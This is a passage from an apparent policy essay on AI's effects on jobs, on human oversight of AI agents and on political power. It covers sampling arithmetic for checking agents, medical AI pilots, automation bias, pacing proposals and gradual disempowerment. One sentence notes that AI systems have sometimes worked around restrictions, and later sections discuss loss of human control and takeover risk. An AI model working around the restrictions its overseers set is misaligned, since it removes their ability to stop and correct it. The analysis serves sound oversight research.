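Another reason for optimism is that people keep inventing new kinds of work. Smith notes that nobody was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation. Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu built the standard model of this process in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, inventors can automate existing tasks or create new ones at which people have the advantage. Automation makes labour cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so the two kinds of invention can keep pace indefinitely. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages, firms end up automating everything.

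Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for AI was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and trying again, all of which people already did. If AI can do each of these tasks, it can do the new job from the first day. The theory of new tasks therefore works well when AI still can't do some tasks, as is true today, but new jobs wouldn't protect workers much if AI could do everything.

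### Work that people want from people

According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes that people's care for each other gives them a lasting advantage over AI. If he is right, some workers can earn more than the wage ceiling. When a client insists on a human carer, the price of computing does not limit what the carer can charge, because the client will not accept AI care as a substitute.

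Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), consider people's preference for human work the strongest reason to expect human labour to last. Their examples are plays, sporting events, coaches, and bars that regulars visit for the hospitality as much as the drink. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI became much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. They probably wouldn't, because they want the child to recover. But as Thompson and colleagues point out, sports fans pay partly for human struggle and achievement, which a faster machine doesn't provide.

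The preference could also weaken over time. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and human priests may become hard to tell from convincing robots.

Such work could support many people even if it were a small part of the economy. If wages make up 60% of income today and the economy grows tenfold, people would need to spend only 6% of their income on human labour to pay the same total wages. *The end of work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, suggests that workers in a very rich society may even demand much higher pay before they agree to work at all. But nothing guarantees that people would spend 6% of their income on human labour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for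 entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

### Working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983. Railways replaced the stagecoach, yet Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount that the number of horses and mules in the US grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* extends this record back 600 years, during which forecasts that technology would make horses redundant repeatedly proved wrong. Horses were eventually replaced all the same, so the fact that human work has survived earlier technologies does not guarantee that it will survive AI.

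US farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). His figures imply a decline of about 3% a year until 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year after that. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). But in 1940, two decades into the change, there was still only one tractor for every four farms and the average farm had two work animals, so the change could have looked gradual at the time.

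Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work after tractors arrived. In 1956 they pulled the planters on about 12% of the land that farmers planted with corn and cotton planters, and they lasted longest in the South, where many farms were too small to pay for a tractor. However, about two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year, which was too little to pay for their keep. Smith adds that the scarce resources were city land for stables and the human time that horses needed, not feed, which had become cheaper. The decline of the horse is therefore an example of the exception that Smith himself makes.

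The comparison between workers and horses also fails because people can learn new jobs. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's observation that horses did not start applying for factory jobs. A farmhand who drove a team of horses could learn to drive a tractor. This ability is an advantage while machines need operators, but the advantage disappears if AI can do every task.

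Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasise that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Property and votes can protect people's incomes even if their work pays nothing, but protecting incomes is a different aim from keeping jobs. Votes can also protect wages, but with a loss of output. Korinek and Suh imagine a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their twenty-year scenario, the government would have to step in around year 14, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually approach everything the economy could have produced.

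Unlike horses, people also buy things, and Albrecht (2026) uses this difference in *You are not a horse* to attack the comparison. Albrecht argues that demand for human labour could fall to zero only if none of the money anyone spends paid for human work at any stage, from design to delivery to cleaning the building. That seems very unlikely, but demand could collapse without reaching zero. American farms had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and still had about 700,000 a century later. And people can hire each other only if they have money, so if wages fell far enough, demand for human work would come increasingly from those who owned capital or received payments from the state.

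### How fast the change might come

Workers could have years to adjust or almost no time, depending on what holds automation back. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only once they can spare the computing, and wages change gradually. In the claims office, a handler's pay might slip while AI agents took over the paperwork, recover as the handler moved on to visiting flooded houses, and stop at the ceiling once AI could do the visits too. If computing is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate some tasks, firms automate each one as soon as someone works out how. A handler who earned a premium for a scarce skill could then lose that premium suddenly.

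Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and they give reasons why it might be slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though the specialised chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer. They also cite a study which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. On the other hand, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling every few months. If methods improve faster than companies can build data centres, computing will be scarcer than methods, which makes the gradual path more likely.

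Korinek and Suh find that wages can fall before they rise, even when computing power is the limiting factor. After a sudden advance, each new data centre replaces more workers and pushes wages down. The displaced workers start to benefit from further investment only once machines have completely taken over the newly automated tasks and those workers have all moved to other jobs.

Politics may slow the change further. AEI reports the argument that owners of old equipment, and workers whose skills were about to become worthless, would probably try to block very rapid change. Moving jobs between AI and people too often could also do damage. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine, then people having to return to it a decade later because AI is better used elsewhere. By then the medical schools would have declined, and few people would be able to take the job back.

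## Can people oversee AI systems that do most of the work?

People can oversee AI that does most of the work if someone can tell in advance which decisions need human review. Otherwise, an employer often has to choose between cheap checks that miss most errors and thorough checks that use up much of what the AI saves. The best medical trial so far is encouraging, but its doctors had trained before AI arrived.

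### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs time, information, the authority to stop the system, and the competence to recognise a bad decision. All four tend to weaken as the volume of work grows, even if nobody intends it.

Time is the easiest limit on oversight to measure. If five people watch over the agents in the claims office, they have two minutes per claim, compared with 24 when handlers settled every claim by hand. They will probably cope by reading the agent's summary instead of the file. If the agent has overlooked the clause that covers burst pipes, its summary will probably omit it too, and the decision to refuse the claim will look reasonable.

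Competence fades more slowly, as staff turn over. Five people who spent years settling claims by hand know what a suspicious repair bill looks like, but their successors will have learned mostly from watching the agents.

Reviewers can also lose some of their authority in practice without any change to their job description. The five reviewers can settle about 100 claims a day by hand, so each day with the agents switched off leaves 1,100 customers waiting. Few people would switch them off on a vague suspicion. As an office relies more on its agents, its staff will want more evidence before stopping them and have less time to collect it. AI systems have also sometimes worked around restrictions, so staff need a technical way to stop the agents and can't rely on instructing them to stop.

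### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of those actions contain a serious error, and a person needs two minutes to check one action. Checking everything takes about 333 hours, a day's work for 42 people. Checking a random 2% takes one person less than seven hours, but the sample will probably contain none of the errors:

*chance of catching at least one error = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of errors)*

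For a 2% sample and ten errors, that is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

| Share checked | Hours a day | Full-time people | Chance of catching at least one error | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 1 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 33 | 4 to 5 | 65% | 1 |
| 26% | 87 | 11 | 95% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 333 | 42 | 100% | 10 |

Eleven people are almost certain to find at least one of the day's ten serious errors, but they let more than seven through. The table also assumes that checkers recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only eight in ten, full checking misses two serious errors a day, and the chance that one person checking a sample catches any falls to 15%.

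Full checking preserves most of the jobs only where it also gives up most of the saving, and that depends on how long the work took before. If each action used to take a person three minutes, the employer had about 63 people doing it. Full checking keeps 42 of those jobs and gives up two-thirds of the saving. If each action used to take twenty minutes, the employer had about 417 people, and full checking keeps only a tenth of the jobs and gives up a tenth of the saving.

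Checking a small sample of decisions can reveal that a system has a problem, but it protects few of the people the system harms. If the agents keep making ten serious errors a day, one person checking 2% of their decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within three working weeks. By then, about 147 of the 150 errors have gone through. An office might accept that many mistakes in routine letters, but hardly in refusals of urgent medical treatment.

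Checkers catch far more errors if they know where to look. If a warning sign flagged the riskiest 10% of actions, and eight of the ten errors were among them, four or five people could check those actions and catch all eight. A random sample of the same size would catch one on average. But the warning usually comes from software too, and nobody checks the actions it wrongly rates as safe.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

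Utah is testing whether doctors can safely review less of an AI system's work as its record grows. In October 2026 the state allowed the company Nolla Health to have an AI issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

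The service starts at $4.99 a month, which helps explain why the review has to shrink. If a physician costs $150 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $5, about a month's fee.

Reviewing 500 patients is a reasonable way to find common errors, but it could easily miss rare ones. If reviewers found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. If they found none in 500, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. But a rate of 0.6% would still mean 300 serious mistakes if the service grew to 50,000 patients. Reviewers would have to find those through the weekly sample, which covers a smaller share of prescriptions as the service grows unless the company enlarges it. Twenty checks a week cover 10% of 200 prescriptions but only 1% of 2,000.

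The pilot limits the damage in other ways. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most mistakes would probably be mild. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lasts twelve months. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law that the agreement does not waive. The agreement also states that the arrangement is not a state endorsement.

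The same record would be less reassuring for stronger medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions two other new pilots in the state, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans. Refilling a heart medicine that a patient should have stopped taking could be far more dangerous than choosing the wrong acne cream, so a regulator would want many more than 500 clean cases before letting doctors step back.

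### Mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening kept a human reader for every case and still saved a great deal of time. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that routine or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back.

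*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson et al., 2023) reported interim results for the first 80,000 women in a mammography screening trial. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the group screened without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

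In the trial, the AI's score was a good warning sign. It directed the second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, while at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. This gives people much closer control than checking a weekly sample. But a programme that starts with two readers per mammogram and always keeps one can cut its readings by only about half. To cut more, it would have to let the AI clear low-risk mammograms alone.

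How a 44% cut in reading affects jobs depends on how many radiologists there are. Where they are scarce, as in Sweden, they can use the time saved to shorten waiting lists or examine the women they call back. An employer with plenty of staff and no queue might cut posts instead.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Human review of an AI's work is useful only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the AI for good reasons. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. Experience helped, but even experts followed wrong suggestions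 too often to be a good safeguard. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a good system, whose suggestions would be wrong much less often.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) describe a 2024 study in which MIT researchers gave radiologists the predictions of a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with the tool. They often overrode its confident predictions, and often gave up their own better judgement when its predictions were uncertain. The tool showed its answers without its reasons, so the radiologists had little basis for judging when to trust it.

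Loss of skill is harder to measure, because it shows only when people work without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where four medical centres introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

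That is a large fall in a short time, and lost skill may not explain all of it. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, also below the 28.4% they had managed before. Either their skill had declined so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The centres performed about 1,380 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so it can't separate these explanations.

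A newer experiment did use random assignment, though it tested learning and not the loss of an existing skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster either. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, and those who let it write the code scored badly. A single session with an unfamiliar library is weak evidence about a whole career, but it suggests that how people use AI matters as much as whether they use it.

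Aviation shows what can happen when people rarely practise a skill but must suddenly use it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. Autor and Manyika recount that the aircraft could still fly, but the pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand, at least nineteen warning messages confused them, and they put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. Airlines can keep pilots in practice with simulators. Few offices have anything similar, though workers such as claims handlers might need it.

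Employers could also run short of people who ever had the skill. Autor and Manyika point out that research assistants, trainee surgeons and pilots learn by doing the tasks that AI is starting to take over. If firms also keep hiring fewer young people for such work, an employer who needs an experienced reviewer in 2036 may find few people who spent the previous decade learning the work.

### Designing AI to collaborate

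David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, would rather design AI to help experts than to replace them. They contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. A pilot who lands with the display keeps both hands on the controls and stays in practice, so there is no sudden handover if the screen fails. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane.

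Their argument depends partly on how reliable a tool must be to be useful. An automatic gearbox is useless unless it works nearly every time, but a stethoscope helps even though it is far from infallible. Automation that falls short can therefore leave people worse off than a more modest tool would. In 1984, General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Michigan, where robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and painted each other. The company closed it in 1992.

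A 2025 study of 2,133 difficult medical cases found that doctors who reviewed suggestions from AI models before answering were right in 15% to 20% more cases than AI alone. Their advantage over doctors working alone was much larger. People and AI made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

That advantage lasts only as long as the person catches mistakes that the AI misses. Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI would probably not be ready to take over whole expert jobs for most of the next decade. Since then, the software tasks that AI can complete have grown from a few hours of skilled work to more than a day, which makes that forecast look too cautious for some kinds of work. If an AI becomes right so often that most human corrections make things worse, keeping a person involved will cause avoidable deaths in medicine and waste money elsewhere. Autor and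 Manyika accept that full automation is sometimes better, and lifts are one example.

Competition is a more immediate problem, because it can reward a firm for removing the person too early. Suppose an automated decision costs $1 and causes a $20,000 loss once in 1,000 cases, while a decision by a person working with AI costs $12 and causes the same loss once in 4,000. The total cost to society is $21 per decision with automation and $17 with collaboration. But if the firm has to pay for only a quarter of the losses it causes, its own costs are $6 with automation and about $13 with collaboration. A firm that keeps the person will lose customers to one that doesn't, even though keeping the person does less harm overall. Making firms pay for all the losses they cause would remove this disadvantage, and so would a law requiring a human decision-maker, if the human had time to decide.

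AI companies face this pressure themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and sped up work on the next model. A company whose engineers studied every line as closely as if they had written it would lose much of that speed and risk falling behind its rivals.

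### Handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and believe that in many cases it should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

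Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, though he added that this judgement could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where AI would make better decisions.

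Rival executives objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", a prediction similar to one Samuel Butler made in 1863.

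Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and argued that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. He said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit the disruption to jobs.

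The distinction between governing and doing a task is clear for a car. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, the passenger chooses the destination, and statistics can show who drives better. The distinction is less clear for an insurer or a benefits office. Refusing a claim is a task, but 1,200 decisions a day add up to a policy on who gets help after a flood, and people disagree about what a good policy is. A government could hand over much of its power one task at a time without deciding to. Amodei's test of legitimacy would require someone to oversee the pattern of decisions as well as each decision. A small random sample is better suited to overseeing the pattern than to overseeing each decision.

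OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company, supports building smarter AI but proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman worry that even an AI that reliably acts for people's good could be beyond their control if it is far beyond their understanding. Nobody would be competent to oversee it, however much time and authority they had. A limit would preserve human control but forgo whatever discoveries a more capable system might have made. It would also require an agreed way to measure how far ahead of people an AI is.

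### Slowing development down

AI systems would be easier to oversee if they improved more slowly. This was part of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build their successors. A company that developed a much more capable model could not use it to improve future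 models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give evaluators time to find out what the new model does before it helps build the next one.

Amodei thinks a complete pause is infeasible. He also doesn't want one, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose AI's benefits. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the wait on its own models and could lengthen it over time.

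Several critics think this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. He supports the waiting period but would rather pause research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Even the longer delay would hardly give workers time to finish a retraining course.

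In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he ought to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not shield a company from liability. But he doubts the strategy behind the plan, in which Anthropic stays at the front so that others copy its safety practices, because this also pushes them to go faster.

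David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, attacks the plan from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can afford but the makers of many small custom models cannot. For example, if compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

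How far this criticism applies depends on whom a law covers. Amodei's outline targets frontier models, and the waiting period would burden the leading companies most, so it seems an unlikely way for a market leader to protect itself. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and a law that covered those as well would be open to Sacks's objection.

In September Sacks had given a simpler answer. He said the leading companies should stop pretending that they need anyone's permission to slow down: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (quoted in Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The companies can slow down whenever they like, and Anthropic says it has delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may just fall behind one that doesn't, and Amodei argues that only a law can bind them all. The companies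 signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen note that no new law had followed by early December.

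## Would people who lost their work also lose their say?

People who lost their work to AI would probably keep the vote, at least at first, but governments and companies might have less reason to care how they voted. People can own property, vote and revolt, which is the best reason to expect them to do better than horses did when tractors arrived. But those protections may work partly because governments and companies need people. No country has yet managed without most of its people's labour, so the evidence has to come from oil states, pensioners and earlier shifts of power.

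### From being needed to being heard

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They write that people have explicit control over the economy, the state and culture through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit control, because these systems have needed their labour, taxes, military service and attention, and would fail if they neglected people too badly. They argue that AI that replaces human work and thought removes this need, and with it the implicit control. Explicit control then weakens too, because people have less leverage to back it up.

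Co-author David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist, explained how this applies to governments in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He repeated political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s. Armies of musketeers were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. The Prussian elite disliked the idea but needed to win wars. If competition led states to give ordinary people schools and influence, it might also lead them to take both away once educated people no longer made a state stronger.

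People have influence in the economy because firms want their labour and their money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and household spending determines what 70 of them are. If output grows to 1,000 units and household spending doubles to 140, people are twice as rich, but their spending determines only 14% of what the economy makes, down from 70%. So people could lose influence even as their living standards rise.

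The cultural part of the argument is the least developed, as Duvenaud's interviewer at 80,000 Hours remarked. In the past, groups whose beliefs made them unable to feed or defend themselves tended to die out or copy their neighbours, which kept most cultures roughly compatible with human survival. If machines did the work, a society could adopt beliefs that were very bad for people without becoming less productive. AI systems would also write much of what people read, and might pass ideas to each other with little human involvement.

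Losses in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules and on making automation seem normal. Looser rules then let it replace more people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions. Even if that is right, it supports only the link from culture to politics.

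*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process might look around 2049. In this scenario, governments rush to help whichever industry is visibly collapsing and ignore the slower decline in people's economic role. Elections still take place, but the winners mostly approve what AI systems recommend, so the real choices happen when those systems select what to recommend.

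### Why the argument needs no hostile AI

Suppose every AI system in the insurance trade does exactly what its owner asks. An insurer replaces most of its claims handlers because its rivals are doing the same. The regulator then buys AI to inspect the insurers because human inspectors can't keep up with them. The finance ministry used to tax the incomes of thousands of handlers and now taxes the profits of a few insurers instead, so ministers give more weight to what insurers want. The public loses influence, although nobody intended it.

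Duvenaud's current example is clickbait. Viewers often regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know it's poor, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving every maker a perfectly obedient AI would not change that. He expects the same pressure in more serious work. Once machines perform surgery better than people do, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon will look irresponsible, even to people who want humans to stay in charge.

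Hostile AI could still be involved. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people lose some influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or a failure to control AI. The gradual loss would make the quick loss easier.

### AI money and oil money

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government funded by oil gains little by educating its citizens and has little to fear if they refuse to pay taxes. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

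Workers could lose much of their financial leverage over a government if most of its revenue came from AI companies. As a rough estimate, if a government raises $100 billion a year and $85 billion of it comes from people's wages and spending, a month-long general strike might cost it about $7 billion. If $90 billion came from AI companies' profits instead, the same strike would cost it less than $1 billion.

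Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. But the share of revenue is a poor warning sign by itself. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to nearly the same degree, yet Norway is a rich democracy with a national fund worth over $300,000 per person, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

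Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, with honest officials and a critical press. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. That is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite broader evidence, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

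Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, were then ruled by one autocrat for decades, and earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because rulers provided public services to prevent a revolt where they feared one was a real danger.

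Oman shows that people whose labour brings in little revenue can still have leverage, though Omanis got only clinics and schools, not the power to replace the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that even this limited leverage would survive advanced AI. A government with automated surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from a revolt, and a ruler who has made concessions can withdraw them later.

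Oil has also only partly freed governments from depending on their people. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. AI that could do all of those jobs would remove more of a government's reasons to listen to people than oil ever has. But rival companies can build competing AI models, whereas an oilfield has one owner. If competition pushed the price of AI down to what it costs to run, most of the gain would go to its users, and less would be concentrated in a few companies that governments could live on. The comparison with oil is therefore strongest if a handful of firms keep the best AI to themselves.

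### Bargaining power at work

Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the payroll study, made a related argument about workers in *The Turing Trap* (2022). If AI imitates people closely enough to replace them, they lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead helps people do things that neither could do alone, people remain indispensable, so they can refuse to cooperate and insist on a share of the gains. People might have this power in one case and not the other even if both kinds of AI made a country equally rich.

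Being indispensable protects only the workers who are indispensable. In the claims office, the five people who review the agents' work might have more bargaining power than any handler had before, because the insurer can't run without them, but the other fifty-five have none. Similarly, a country could have many indispensable experts and still not need the work of most of its people.

High pay doesn't guarantee bargaining power for long either. Autor and Kausik estimate that more automation would currently raise wages, but they warn that a fall in labour's share of income could threaten democratic stability if workers own little capital. They note that monarchs or a few favoured oligarchs often control mineral-rich countries. They count Norway as an exception because its oil fund plausibly benefits most citizens.

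### Pensioners and other people outside work

Pensioners seem to contradict the idea that people who lose their work also lose their say. Most have stopped working, yet they are more likely to vote than any other age group and have great political influence, according to an article on older voters in The Political Quarterly, a British journal. By the same account, Prime Minister Theresa May lost her parliamentary majority in 2017 partly because of a proposal to use people's property wealth to pay for their social care.

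Pensioners have clearly not lost their say by leaving work. The political scientist Tim Vlandas even fears that ageing democracies will run their economies for the old at the expense of the young. Alexander-Shaw, in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, finds the British evidence more mixed. Age has mattered in votes on single issues, such as Brexit, but people's interests in broader economic policy don't divide neatly by age.

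However, pensioners live in societies that still need workers. A government that treated pensioners badly would anger their working children and everyone who expects to retire. Many pensioners also own homes and savings built up while working, which a generation that never had jobs would lack. Their example shows that some voters can keep their say without being useful to the state, but not whether voters would keep it if hardly any of them were useful.

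Duvenaud agreed with Rob Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that Britain would not turn autocratic as soon as AI took over its jobs. But he expects support for democracy, and people's ability to resist its decline, to fade over time. He thinks the need for workers already limits what governments do, and gives two examples from Canada. In his view, the government ended its pandemic lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because it needed people to run the economy. During a season of forest fires, the province of New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods but let industry continue there.

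The lockdowns are weak evidence, because voters were tired of them too. The forest ban is better evidence, because the province treated work and leisure differently even though the danger was the same. But a temporary ban on walks is much less serious than the loss of political freedom.

Duvenaud also thinks that mass unemployment would make governments less tolerant of protest. If most people lived on payments from the state, the main way to get richer would be to campaign for a bigger payment, and they would have plenty of time to do it. A government under that much pressure might restrict protest just to keep functioning. Wiblin doubted that competition with other countries would be fierce enough to force governments to do this while people still had money and wanted to defend their rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and agree to avoid it.

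### Institutions that survive in name

Norway and the study of oil discoveries suggest that good institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. But one of Duvenaud's own examples shows that an institution can also survive after losing its power. British monarchs once held real power, and nobody abolished the monarchy when they lost it. Decisions moved bit by bit to Parliament and elsewhere until the monarch was a figurehead. Voters could lose their power in the same way, with elections still held regularly but having little effect on decisions.

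The monarchy's loss of power was good for nearly everyone else, because power passed to a wider group of people. AI could instead shift power to a narrower group. This shift could also be hard to notice, since each step might look like an improvement. For example, Duvenaud expects that politicians who use AI advisers will represent voters better at first.

### Would the owners of AI stay in charge?

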